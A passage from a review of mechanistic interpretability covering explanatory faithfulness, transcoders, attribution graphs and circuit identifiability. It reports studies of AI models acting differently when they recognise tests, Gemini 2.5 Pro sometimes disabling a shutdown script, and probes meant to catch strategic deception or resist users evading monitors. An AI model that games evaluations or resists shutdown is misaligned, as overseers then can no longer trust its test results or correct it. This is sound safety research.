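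According to Ross, in *Dynamical Models and Explanation*, the mechanists Kaplan and Craver also hold that models become more explanatory as they include more relevant detail. Ross rejects both this claim and the mapping requirement, but this claim is easier to give up. If "relevant" means relevant to the question someone is asking, there is little wrong with the claim, but it gives no reason to prefer a list of 26 heads to a short algorithm when the algorithm is correct.

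Povich, a mechanist replying to Weiskopf, points out that both sides expect explanations to answer questions about what would have happened under different conditions and to make the phenomenon easier to control. They disagree about which models can do that. Neither side treats a match on a sample of outputs as sufficient, and Egan requires the system to actually compute the function, which takes more than matching it on any sample.

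### A standard written for neural networks

Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply the mechanist view to interpretability. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match too. More exactly, an explanation that specifies what the activations should be at each layer is explanatorily faithful over a set of inputs to the extent that, at each layer, the specified activations closely match the network's real ones on those inputs.

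This distinguishes the recursive factorial program from the iterative one. It also makes faithfulness a matter of degree that depends on the set of inputs, so an explanation can be faithful on one set and not on another.

The definition is hard to apply. The three-step procedure for names doesn't specify any activations, so someone has to decide which pattern of numbers counts as "this name is repeated" before anyone can check it, and they may choose badly. Matching activations also doesn't test causes. A network can carry information that it never uses, so an explanation could get all the activations right while misdescribing which of them affect the output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say elsewhere that an explanation must match the network's causal structure at each stage. This standard is stronger than their formal definition, much closer to Kaplan and Craver's, and the better one to use.

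They also set four conditions for an explanation to count as mechanistic interpretability:

- It must be model-level, meaning that it explains the network's probabilities for the next token and not the behaviour of a larger system that adds tools or repeated sampling.
- It must be ontic, meaning that it refers to things that really exist in the network.
- It must be causal-mechanistic, meaning that it gives a continuous chain of causes from input to output, without gaps.
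- It must be falsifiable, so that evidence could show it to be wrong.

Few published analyses would fully meet the third condition. The 2022 study, for example, did not analyse the MLPs. It seems more reasonable to treat the absence of gaps as an ideal than as a requirement, much as Craver allows for mechanism "sketches" that contain gaps. He warns that words such as "encode", "process" and "represent" can hide the gaps, because they seem to describe an activity even when nobody knows what the activity is.

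Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science to address how we could know that the features in an explanation are real. According to this argument, the success of scientific theories in making new predictions would be a miracle if the theories were not at least roughly true. This is a serious reason to infer truth from success, but only when the predictions are new. Ptolemy's system predicted the positions of the planets well for centuries, but it was built to do that. Galileo then saw through his telescope that Venus passes through a full set of phases, which Ptolemy's arrangement doesn't allow. The argument does apply to the 2022 study's successful prediction about repeated names, because that prediction was new.

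All this assumes that people could understand a faithful explanation if they had one, an assumption that Ayonrinde and Jaburi call explanatory optimism. The strong form is that humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems, given enough time and good tools. The weak form is that they can understand most of it. But networks may rely on "alien concepts" that nobody can translate into human terms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi present explanatory optimism as a conjecture, give no arguments for it, and leave a precise statement of it to others. If even the weak form is false, researchers may have to choose between faithful explanations and ones that anyone can follow.

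In *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) argue that explaining an AI system piece by piece doesn't reveal how it works as a whole, and that researchers should use the coordinated discovery strategies of the life sciences, in which different kinds of experiment inform one another. The history of the action potential supports their argument. Hodgkin recognised that electrical measurements alone could not identify the mechanism, and researchers needed biochemistry to find the ion channels.

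### Judging an analysis by what it can do

Some of the people best placed to find such explanations have stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), say they were disappointed by the progress of that work, including their own. They now start with a "North Star", a goal that would help advanced AI go well. They then choose a proxy task that they can measure on today's models, where success should be evidence of progress towards the goal. They recommend trying the simplest methods first, whether or not these involve looking inside the model.

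Nanda and colleagues' leading example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. Its measured rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. A team led by Jack Lindsey took a direction in the model's activations associated with being tested, derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour then rose to about 8%. Nanda and colleagues stress that the method was effective even though the researchers had a "highly incomplete understanding" of what was happening in the model.

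The pragmatists are, if anything, more critical of reproduction than the mechanists are. The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features and then reconstruct the original activations from them. The team measured progress by reconstruction accuracy for a given number of active features. They now think this was a mistake, because they had no idea what a lower but still substantial error would allow anyone to do.

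The team learned more from a practical test. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, for example to detect whether a request is harmful. Probes built on a few readable features mostly held up no better than ordinary ones on unfamiliar kinds of text, although the team had expected them to. Results like this led the team to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though it still finds them useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

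### When does success on a proxy carry over?

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, accept that measurable tasks are useful but think the pragmatic view assumes what it is trying to avoid. Success on a proxy task matters only if it is evidence about the real goal. Several different mechanisms inside the model could produce success on the proxy, and only some of them would also produce success on the goal. So the proxy supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out the explanations under which success would not carry over to the goal. This is a demand for identifiability, meaning that the evidence should single out one explanation, or at least a group of explanations that agree about what we want to know.

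The Sonnet 4.5 experiment illustrates this. The model may have behaved worse because it no longer recognised the tests, in which case 8% is a better estimate of its ordinary behaviour than 0%. But subtracting the direction may also have weakened something else, such as the model's caution, and so caused misbehaviour that would not otherwise occur. The rise from 0% is consistent with both explanations. Nanda and colleagues themselves describe ruling out such side effects as a core difficulty.

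Joshi and colleagues cite the disappointing probes as evidence for their view. Several signals may occur together in the training text, so a probe can learn to use any of them. If some of them stop occurring together in new text, the probe fails. Joshi and colleagues attribute this to training data that did not determine which features should carry over. They say that, similarly, edits to a model's stored facts disappear when someone rephrases the question, and steering directions become unreliable on unfamiliar prompts.

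Both sides of the dispute therefore draw on the same result. Pragmatists see a proxy task working as intended, since it exposed a weakness that reconstruction error had hidden. Joshi and colleagues see a failure that a better theory would have made predictable. Both are right about what happened, but the probe failures give only limited support to the proposed remedy. They show that success in training is not enough, without showing that a probe satisfying conditions for identifiability would have kept working after the same change of text. Checking whether those conditions hold in a large language model may also be as difficult as testing the probe directly.

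*Balancing Rigor and Utility* mostly agrees with the pragmatists but makes a second criticism, that they never say how a researcher would notice that a proxy had stopped tracking its goal. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge the danger. A lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could get a perfect score on a benchmark and miss strategic deception. They advise researchers to keep looking for ways the proxy and the goal could diverge, and to test on different data. This is good advice, but it can only uncover divergences that somebody thinks of.

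The pragmatists' best answer is that a proxy task can itself test an explanation. If a researcher claims to understand a behaviour, the task can be to make a prediction that would fail if the claim were false. In one exercise they describe, some researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and others tried to discover it. A researcher might also look for the smallest change to a prompt that stops a model from deceiving its user.

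Nanda and colleagues followed this approach when they investigated why a model resisted being switched off. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of mathematics problems and told it that it would be shut down if it asked for the next one. It could prevent this by disabling a script, and sometimes did. One explanation was a drive for self-preservation. After reading the model's written reasoning, the researchers suspected that it was simply confused by conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. If so, clearer instructions should stop it from resisting. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied.

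This is what Joshi and colleagues ask for, done without analysing the model's internals. The researchers identified two rival explanations and found a case where the two predict different results. The evidence counts strongly against a drive that overrides clear instructions. It counts less against a weak preference for continuing that gives way to explicit instructions, and checking for that preference would require a further test with vague instructions.

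So the dispute is mostly about how many rival explanations a researcher has to rule out, and that depends on what the result is for. Pragmatists only have to rule out the explanations that would make their method fail where they intend to use it, even if more than one explanation remains. Joshi and colleagues are right that counting successes on the original task can't do this. Pragmatists' goals also usually concern future models, and no test on a current model can show that a method will work on those. A method that works on Sonnet 4.5 may fail on a successor that recognises tests in a different way.

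### Which uses need which link?

Steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations, depends least on the link to the network. If subtracting a direction reliably reduces some behaviour, the direction is useful even if the model doesn't normally use it to produce that behaviour. Joshi and colleagues call such a direction a "control handle", and distinguish it from a variable in the model's own computation. They suggest that steering may only require identifying the group of dimensions that contains a concept, whereas editing a single stored fact requires separating the individual variables within the group. The user still needs to know what else the handle affects. The link to the phenomenon matters even for steering, because a direction that removes apologetic openings is of little use to someone who wants to change whether the model helps.

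Monitoring can also work without identifying causes, at least in stable conditions. Craver notes that a barometer predicts the weather without explaining it. But a barometer also falls when someone carries it up a mountain, so its user has to know that altitude affects the reading. A probe for deception has the same weakness. It needs a strong link to the phenomenon, since it must track deception in general and not just the examples in its training data. It needs a stronger link to the network when conditions are likely to change, for instance because developers retrain the model or users try to get around the monitor. Joshi and colleagues think that a two-way classifier requires only a weak form of identification, which keeps the two classes separable by a straight boundary. That may be enough to build a probe, but it doesn't guarantee that a boundary fitted to one kind of text will separate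 the classes correctly in another.

Diagnosing a model means finding out why it did something, which requires the link to the network. An explanation that reproduces the behaviour doesn't help if a rival explanation also reproduces it but requires a different remedy. For example, a developer would rewrite the prompt for a confused model, but might have to retrain one that was trying to preserve itself. Someone investigating a single incident only needs the right cause for that incident, though. They don't have to show that all models, or even the same model on other tasks, behave badly for the same reason.

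Guarantees need both links in their strongest form. A developer who promises that a model will never help with some dangerous task is making a claim about inputs that nobody has tried. The analysis must account for every route to the behaviour, and the measured behaviour must cover everything that the promise covers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi likewise expect guarantees to require more precise explanations than steering or monitoring. Even a perfect explanation of the network would not be enough, because people mostly use networks inside larger systems that search the web, run programs or combine several models. To extend a guarantee about the probability of the next token to such a system, somebody must also show how the rest of the system uses those tokens.

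## Can an analysis match a network's outputs and still describe the wrong computation?

An analysis can match a network's outputs and still describe the wrong computation. Researchers have shown this with networks so small that they know exactly what the right computation is. The risk is greatest when someone trains a second, more readable model to imitate a network and then studies the imitation, because the imitation can reproduce every output through a different computation. Anthropic used this method for some of its most detailed accounts of what happens inside its Claude models.

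### Describing activations and imitating a computation

A transcoder is like a sparse autoencoder, except that it takes an MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output instead of reconstructing the input. Its encoder turns the input into a long list of feature activations, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder adds together output patterns, one for each active feature. If the prediction is good enough, a researcher can replace the MLP in the network with the transcoder.

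Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, thinks that researchers, Olah included, didn't appreciate how big a change it was to move from autoencoders to transcoders. An autoencoder's features describe the network's actual activations. A poor choice of features can make the network's computation hard to follow, but it won't mislead anyone about what the activations contain. A transcoder also describes a method for getting from the input to the output, and the network may use a different one, just as two programs can sort a list by different methods.

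A transcoder has to match the network at every layer, so it can only go wrong one step at a time. This gives some protection against describing the wrong computation. Similarly, two sorting programs with the same memory contents after every step are probably the same program. But a transcoder can still get a single step wrong, and a newer kind of transcoder has more room for this error.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used cross-layer transcoders to study an 18-layer model and Claude 3.5 Haiku. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads from one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The predicted MLP output at layer 3, for example, is

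*ŷ*₃ = *W*₁→₃ *a*₁ + *W*₂→₃ *a*₂ + *W*₃→₃ *a*₃

where *a*₁ is the list of feature activations at layer 1 and *W*₁→₃ is the decoder from layer 1 to layer 3. Training minimises the prediction error over all layers, plus a penalty for active features.

A cross-layer transcoder is meant to avoid counting the same thing many times. Given the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders, one per layer, produced a chain of seven steps, all Copenhagen features activating one another. The cross-layer transcoder reduced them all to features at layer 1. The result is much easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues point out that it can misdescribe the mechanism. In the per-layer version, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two kinds then reinforce each other. The cross-layer version doesn't show this, so it is wrong about the mechanism if the network really works that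 way.

### Attribution graphs

Researchers can replace all of a network's MLPs with transcoder features and study the resulting replacement model, which is easier to interpret than the original. The best replacement model for the 18-layer network chose the same next token as the original on 50% of a varied set of prompts. To exclude easy cases, the set contained only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence.

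Matching the original model half the time is not enough for studying a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues build a "local" replacement model for each prompt. They hold the attention patterns fixed at their values in the original run and add back the transcoder's errors as constant corrections. Every activation and output then matches the original exactly. But the corrections guarantee this match whatever the transcoder does, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge.

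An attribution graph maps the computation in the local replacement model. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the corrections and the possible outputs. A connection's strength is the activation of the first feature multiplied by the weight linking it to the second. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG", the graph has three main paths. They start at the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", pass through features that promote each word's first letter, and meet at a feature that promotes "DAG". Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph shows what information moved from one word to another, but not why it moved.

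All of this describes the replacement model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares that model to a model organism, which a biologist studies to learn about another animal. To test whether a graph also holds for the original model, researchers change the original's activations and look at its answer. If a graph shows a "Texas" feature leading to the name of the state capital, they can suppress that feature and put in one for California. The original model then answers "Sacramento". *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* notes that the test is partly independent of the replacement, because the feature comes from the transcoder but the answer comes from the original.

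How much such tests support a claim depends on how detailed it is. Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, and the graphs predicted the effects on other features fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.72. They also made the same changes in both the local replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the effects in the two models were similar (about 0.8 on a scale where 1 means exactly the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over the following layers.

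Some of the agreement is also almost guaranteed. Suppose a graph shows feature A activating B, and B activating C. When the experimenters suppress A, they directly change B's inputs, so B is almost bound to fall. Only the effect on C tests the graph. Experimenters also often had to push a feature far below zero, rather than just switch it off, to change the answer. So these tests are good evidence that certain groups of features matter, but much weaker evidence for the specific connections between them.

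### A feature for one data point

With a large language model, nobody can compare the wiring with the right answer. Olah therefore used a network that does something trivial, replacing each number in a list with its absolute value. It does this with two neurons per number:

*y* = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. For *x* = −0.4, the first neuron gives 0 and the second gives 0.4. The network handles each number in the list separately.

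Olah trained a transcoder on random lists in which each number was either zero or somewhere between −1 and 1. It ended up with almost exactly the right features, one for each neuron. Olah then made one particular list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else, turn up again and again in the training data. Call this list *p*. When *p* made up only 5% of the data, the transcoder already had an extra feature of the form

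*p* × ReLU(λ(*p* · *x*) − *b*)

where λ and *b* are numbers set in training and *p* · *x* is the sum of the first three entries of *x*. To see what this does, take λ = 1 and *b* = 2. On the repeated list the sum is 3, so the feature has activation 1 and writes out *p*, which is the correct answer. On a list with a single 1 in it, the sum is at most 1 and the feature stays off. It is a detector for one memorised input.

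The original network has no such detector and processes *p* like any other list. The transcoder learned one because training penalised it for having many features active, and the detector reduces the number of active features it needs for *p* from three to one. Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty, and found that their product determined whether such features appeared. Repetition and penalties are both normal in practice, since internet text contains many repeated passages and transcoders need a penalty to be readable. Language models do memorise some passages, so a researcher who finds such a detector in a real transcoder can't tell from the feature alone whether the model has memorised the text or only the transcoder has.

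### Matching the Jacobian

The two mechanisms give the same output for *p*, but their outputs would differ if *p* were slightly different. If the first number in *p* changes from 1 to 0.9, only the first output of the original network changes. In the example with λ = 1, the detector's activation falls from 1 to 0.9, which lowers all three outputs.

The Jacobian is the table of these sensitivities, with one entry for how much each output changes in response to a small change in each input. At *p*, the original network's table has ones along the diagonal and zeros elsewhere in the three places that matter. The detector's table has ones in all nine positions. Olah therefore added a second penalty to the training:

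‖*J*(MLP) − *J*(transcoder)‖²

The penalty is the sum of the squared differences between the two tables. Computing whole tables would take a lot of computation for a large model, but multiplying both by a random list of numbers and comparing the results gives the same penalty on average and takes much less. With this penalty, the memorising feature disappeared, although the features for the first three numbers were still slightly off.

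Olah presents this as a preliminary result and describes two problems. Training might reduce the penalty in a useless way, by creating features that have large weights but are only barely active. These features have a big effect on the Jacobian but contribute little to the output. A perfect match may also be undesirable. If a network spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, activating that feature causes small changes in how the layer responds to the others. These changes appear in the Jacobian, but a good explanation should leave them out.

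Two procedures that give the same outputs for every input in some range also have the same Jacobian throughout that range, even if their intermediate steps differ, so comparing those Jacobians cannot tell the procedures apart. Comparing Jacobians can expose a wrong mechanism within a single layer, where there are no intermediate steps to get wrong. An analysis of several layers has to make the comparison at each layer separately.

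Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, applied the test to real language models. In Gemma 3 4B, the similarity between the Jacobians of an MLP and its transcoder was only about 0.3, where 1 would be a perfect match. Nearly all of that similarity came from features that were close copies of single neurons in the original network. The remaining features together reached only about 0.05. These features also depended heavily on the transcoder's random starting weights. Two transcoders with a million features each, trained identically except for their starting weights, had only about 22,000 features in common.

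Given Olah's second warning, nobody should expect a score of 1, and it's unclear what a good score would be. But 0.05 is low enough to suggest that most of the features that don't copy a neuron capture little of how the MLP responds to small changes. Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that keeping only the network's most active neurons and applying a simple correction predicted its final output better than transcoders did, even though the transcoders reconstructed the MLP's output more accurately. So some of what a transcoder gets right makes no difference to the network's behaviour.

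Other evidence favours transcoders. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares them with sparse autoencoders on a testbed whose true features are known in advance. The output patterns of a transcoder's features had an average similarity of 0.709 to the true ones, compared with 0.465 for a sparse autoencoder. Transcoders may therefore be better at finding features within one layer but still be unreliable for showing how those features interact.

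### Two steps rewritten as one

Cross-layer transcoders can fail in a way that ordinary transcoders can't. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 paper by Lange and colleagues, shows this with a network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Each input is 1 (true) or −1 (false), and the expression is true when a differs from b and c differs from d.

Lange and colleagues set the weights by hand, so there is no doubt about what the network does. The first layer has four neurons:

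- e = ReLU(a − b − 1)
- f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
- g = ReLU(c − d − 1)
- h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a is 1 and b is −1, then e is 1. If a is −1 and b is 1, then f is 1. If a and b are equal, e and f are both 0. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer has a single neuron, i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which gives 1 if a differs from b and c differs from d, and 0 otherwise. The network needs two steps, and the second uses only the results of the first.

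The network has four inputs with two possible values each, which gives 16 combinations. The researchers recorded the network's activations on all 16 and trained a cross-layer transcoder with 32 features at each layer. When the penalty on active features was strong enough, the transcoder reconstructed the outputs of both layers perfectly without ever activating a second-layer feature.

Instead, it used eight first-layer features as a lookup table. Four of them each activate on one of the four inputs that make the expression true, and write the intermediate values and the final answer at the same time. The other four activate when one of the two pairs is equal, and cancel the corresponding intermediate values. A reader of this transcoder would conclude that the network computes the answer directly from the inputs. An ordinary set of transcoders trained on the same network also reconstructed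 everything perfectly, but its second-layer features read e, f, g and h, as the real neuron does.

Comparing outputs on the 16 inputs can't distinguish the two accounts, because both are always right. We have to interfere with the computation halfway through. When a = 1, b = −1, c = 1 and d = −1, the first layer gives e = 1 and g = 1, with f and h at 0, so the second layer gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If we run the network again on the same input but force e to 0 before the second layer uses it, the sum becomes 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, and the network's answer changes to 0. The lookup table still predicts 1, because its prediction depends only on a, b, c and d, which haven't changed.

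The researchers argue that the usual training penalty favours this kind of mistake. For each feature, the penalty used by Ameisen and colleagues is

tanh(*c* × ‖*W*‖ × *a*)

where *c* is a constant, *a* is the feature's activation and ‖*W*‖ is the length of all its decoder patterns joined into one long list. The function tanh rises with its input but levels off at 1. If a feature writes equally strongly to four layers instead of one, the joined list is only twice as long, since lengths add up as the square root of the sum of squares. Four separate features of the same strength would cost four times as much as one. Some transcoders limit only the number of active features, and for those, writing to extra layers is free. Either way, it is cheaper for an early feature to write an answer several layers ahead than for a later feature to compute it.

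One remedy is to add up the lengths of the patterns for each layer separately, which removes the discount. The researchers considered this the most promising fix but had not tried it when they first presented the work. Someone who tried it informally on Qwen 3 models reported little difference in how the active features were spread across layers. Another option is to let each feature write only to the next few layers, which would prevent the longest shortcuts but not short ones like the one in the XOR network.

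### Do real transcoders do this?

If the argument about the penalty is right, cross-layer transcoders for language models should rely too much on early layers. Lange and colleagues found this in GPT-2 small, where the first layer of their cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Ordinary transcoders trained in otherwise the same way had similar numbers of active features across layers, so the imbalance was not simply a property of GPT-2's activations.

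They then compared attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B, using transcoders that other groups had trained. With ordinary transcoders, every layer contributed about equally to the predicted token, but with the cross-layer transcoder, nearly all the contribution came from the first two layers.

Ordinary and cross-layer transcoders can lead a researcher to different conclusions about the same output. Gemma 2 has memorised the MIT License, a software licence that contains the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". In the ordinary transcoders, two kinds of features appear to combine to produce "sell". Some promote forms of that word, while others respond to lists of present-tense verbs and promote another such verb. On this account, the model uses its general knowledge of grammar and adds a memorised correction. The graph from the cross-layer transcoder has no counterpart to the verb-list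 features. It leads almost directly from early features to the answer, as though the model were reciting the phrase from memory.

The researchers have some evidence that the verb-list features are real. The features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs, and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell", and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had invented. So the features are not specific to one memorised text and can affect the model's choice of verb form.

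This evidence is indirect, because nobody knows how Gemma 2 really completes the licence, so there is no right answer to compare the two accounts with. The model may recite it, in which case the cross-layer transcoder is right and the ordinary ones have added structure that plays no part in the answer. A concentration in early layers doesn't prove a mistake either, because a cross-layer transcoder is supposed to represent a feature that persists through many layers once, at the beginning. The researchers make the same point about the licence example, and add that a lookup table is easy with 16 inputs but may not be feasible for real text.

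Later work has only partly repeated the pattern. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder on Qwen3-8B with 360 active features per token, whose division among the 36 layers was learned in training. The third layer received 13.8 on average, more than expected for a layer that is easy to reconstruct, and the last received 0.9. Zhuo and colleagues attribute the early surplus to how little it takes to write to later layers. But the largest share, 14.4, went to layer 16, in the middle of the network, so the features did not concentrate at the start as they did in GPT-2 small.

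Zhuo and colleagues also report more complete attribution graphs, meaning that more of the influence on the answer runs through features and less through corrections. This is useful, but it doesn't test the mechanism, because the lookup table for the XOR network also reconstructs everything perfectly and needs no corrections.

Shabalin and Piotrowski provide more indirect evidence. In two publicly available cross-layer transcoders, they found that the features that wrote most to later layers least resembled any neuron in the original network. They describe this result as preliminary, and a feature can be real without resembling a single neuron.

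### Does it matter if the predictions are right?

A reader of the XOR result objected that a wrong mechanism matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs. The reader suggested testing whether the transcoder and the network disagree on inputs other than 1 and −1.

Working through the network's neurons on one example shows why this is a good suggestion. Let a = 2, b = −1, c = 1 and d = 1. The expression should be false because c and d are equal. But e is 2 + 1 − 1 = 2, so the second layer gives 2 − 1 = 1, and the network outputs "true". Anyone who knows the two-step mechanism can predict this error. The lookup table was fitted only to combinations of 1 and −1. The transcoder would produce some output for a 2, but its training gives us no reason to trust that output.

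The researchers agreed that a faithful replacement should behave like the original on new data, but replied that faithfulness requires more. Like the two factorial programs, two networks might use different methods and still multiply any pair of numbers correctly. An accurate account of one network's method would then be wrong for the other. The objector did not dispute their definition of faithfulness, but still cared only about wrong predictions.

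The objection is reasonable for someone who only uses the network's answers. If two methods of multiplication agree on all numbers, it makes no difference to that person which one the network uses. It matters more to someone who wants to monitor or change the network partway through its computation. In the XOR network, no input with a = 1 and b = −1 makes e equal to 0, so the test that exposes the lookup table requires interfering with the network. But researchers do interfere with networks, for example when they subtract a direction from a model's activations to stop it recognising tests. To predict the effect, they need to know which later steps use those activations.

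Researchers also rarely know that two accounts agree on every input, since they can check only a tiny fraction of the texts a language model might receive. Craver's point about explanations applies to the unchecked texts, and knowing the mechanism also helps predict the model's behaviour on them.

### Returning to the network's own neurons

Researchers can avoid building a faulty imitation of a network by studying its original neurons. They turned to autoencoders and transcoders because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that circuits made of the original MLP neurons can be about as sparse as circuits made of learned features. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what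 activates them. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Cammarata goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers misread the classic evidence that neurons mix unrelated concepts, and can now study networks directly.

According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team has also changed its priorities. It used to focus mainly on breaking networks down into understandable components, but over the past year it has moved towards work that can help with safety sooner, such as monitoring models and investigating the causes of unwanted behaviour.

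Working with the original neurons removes one source of error, because every part in the analysis exists in the network. It seems less likely to help with fine detail. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that transcoders had features for specific two-word phrases that almost no single neuron picked out. Researchers also still have to interpret what the parts do, and they can get this wrong even without a replacement model.

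### Quantities that the network contains but does not use

Darade and Thorat (2026) give an example of this in *Represented Is Not Computed*. They trained transformers to find the digit at position *D* of a number *N* written in base *B*, counting positions from 0 on the right. The textbook solution is to divide *N* by *B* to the power *D*, round down, and take the remainder after dividing the result by *B*. For position 1 of 255 in base 10, 255 divided by 10 is 25.5, which rounds down to 25, and the remainder after dividing 25 by 10 is 5.

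Darade and Thorat trained three 10-layer networks with different random seeds, using numbers from 0 to 999 and bases from 2 to 30. The networks averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of number and base that were absent from the training data.

Darade and Thorat then looked for the intermediate results of the textbook solution using probes, simple formulas that estimate a quantity. A probe's score, R², is 1 for a perfect estimate. At the place in the prompt where *D* appears, probes recovered the power *B*ᴰ with a score of 1.00 and the quotient *N*/*B*ᴰ, before and after rounding, with 0.96. They recovered the final answer with a score of 0.94 late in the network, at the place where it writes its output. A similar formula given only *N*, *B* and *D* scored 0.25 for the power and 0.50 for the quotients. Taken alone, these scores suggest that the network follows the textbook solution, working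 out the quotient at *D* and passing it on to the output.

One reason for doubt is that the probes also did well on untrained networks with random weights, sometimes nearly as well as on the trained ones. An untrained network can't be using the quotient to solve the task. Its activations mix the three inputs in so many ways that a probe can compute quantities the network never uses.

Darade and Thorat used a form of activation patching to find out what the output reads from *D*. At every layer, they replaced what the output positions read from *D* with what those positions would have read there in a second prompt, and left the rest of the computation unchanged. If the output were reading the quotient, then a second prompt with a different *N* or a different base should change the answer, because the quotient depends on both.

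| What differed in the second prompt | Kept the first prompt's answer | Gave the second prompt's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Only the number *N* | 100% | 0% |
| Only the base *B* | 100% | 0% |
| Only the position *D* | 0% | 99.84% |

So the output gets from this position which digit to report, but no information about the number or the base that affects the answer. The timing doesn't fit the textbook account either. Blocking the output's attention to *D* in layers 4 to 9 left accuracy at 99.75%, though the quotient was still easy to decode there. Blocking it in only the first two layers cut accuracy to 73%. Darade and Thorat also searched for a small set of attention routes that could do most of the task alone. In the set they found, information about *N*, *B* and *D* stayed mostly separate until it reached the output.

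They claim only to have ruled out what the probes had seemed to show, that the network calculates the quotient at *D* and sends it to the output. They did not work out how the output positions combine the three inputs, so the network might still calculate something like the quotient there.

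## Do the standard tests single out one explanation?

Darade and Thorat designed an experiment that could refute a specific account of their networks. Most searches for circuits use a more general check, which is whether the circuit's outputs match the network's. This check identifies the right explanation only if the wrong ones fail it, and several groups have tried to find out how many wrong ones pass.

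### The faithfulness score

A faithfulness score measures how closely a circuit's output matches the whole network's when researchers ablate everything outside the circuit. The 87% that Wang and colleagues reported for GPT-2 small is one version, based on the lead of the right name over the wrong one. Newer studies often compare all the probabilities for the next token. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, define the score of a circuit *S* as

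*F*(*S*) = −(the average over prompts of *D*(*p* ‖ *q*))

where *p* is the network's list of probabilities on a prompt and *q* is the circuit's. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

*D*(*p* ‖ *q*) = the sum over tokens of *p* × log(*p*/*q*)

The divergence is 0 when the two lists are identical and grows as they differ more. Because of the minus sign, higher scores are better, and the best possible score is 0. Suppose the network gives "Mary" a probability of 90% and "John" 10%. A circuit that gives them 80% and 20% scores −0.04 on this prompt, and one that gives them 60% and 40% scores −0.23, though both circuits would answer "Mary".

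A circuit's score depends partly on how it is tested. Researchers can replace the signals from outside the circuit with zeros, averages or signals from other prompts, and each choice gives the circuit different inputs. The score also depends on whether they keep only the connections they selected or every connection that leaves a selected component. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that keeping every such connection raised accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points, depending on the model.

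Automated methods also use scores like this to search for circuits. ACDC, a widely used program, tries removing each connection in turn and discards those whose removal barely changes the output. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which is faster, estimates each connection's importance from how sensitive the output is to that connection, then keeps the highest-ranked ones. So a weakness in the score can affect both which circuit researchers find and how good they think it is.

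### Every explanation of a tiny network

The identifiability that Joshi and colleagues ask for comes from statistics, where a quantity is identifiable if enough data would determine its value. If we can only measure the sum of two numbers, we can't identify either of them, however often we repeat the measurement. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to interpretability. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed set of standards. They treat two explanations of the same behaviour as conflicting if the explanations describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

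They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute the XOR of two inputs, because nobody can check every candidate explanation in a large network. They then followed two strategies that researchers use on larger networks.

One strategy is to find a circuit and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible sub-network with the rest of the network deleted, and 85 of them always gave the right answer. For each of these circuits, they looked for ways to label the neurons with logic gates, such as AND and OR, that fitted the neurons' activations. They found about 536 labellings per circuit on average, or roughly 45,500 in all.

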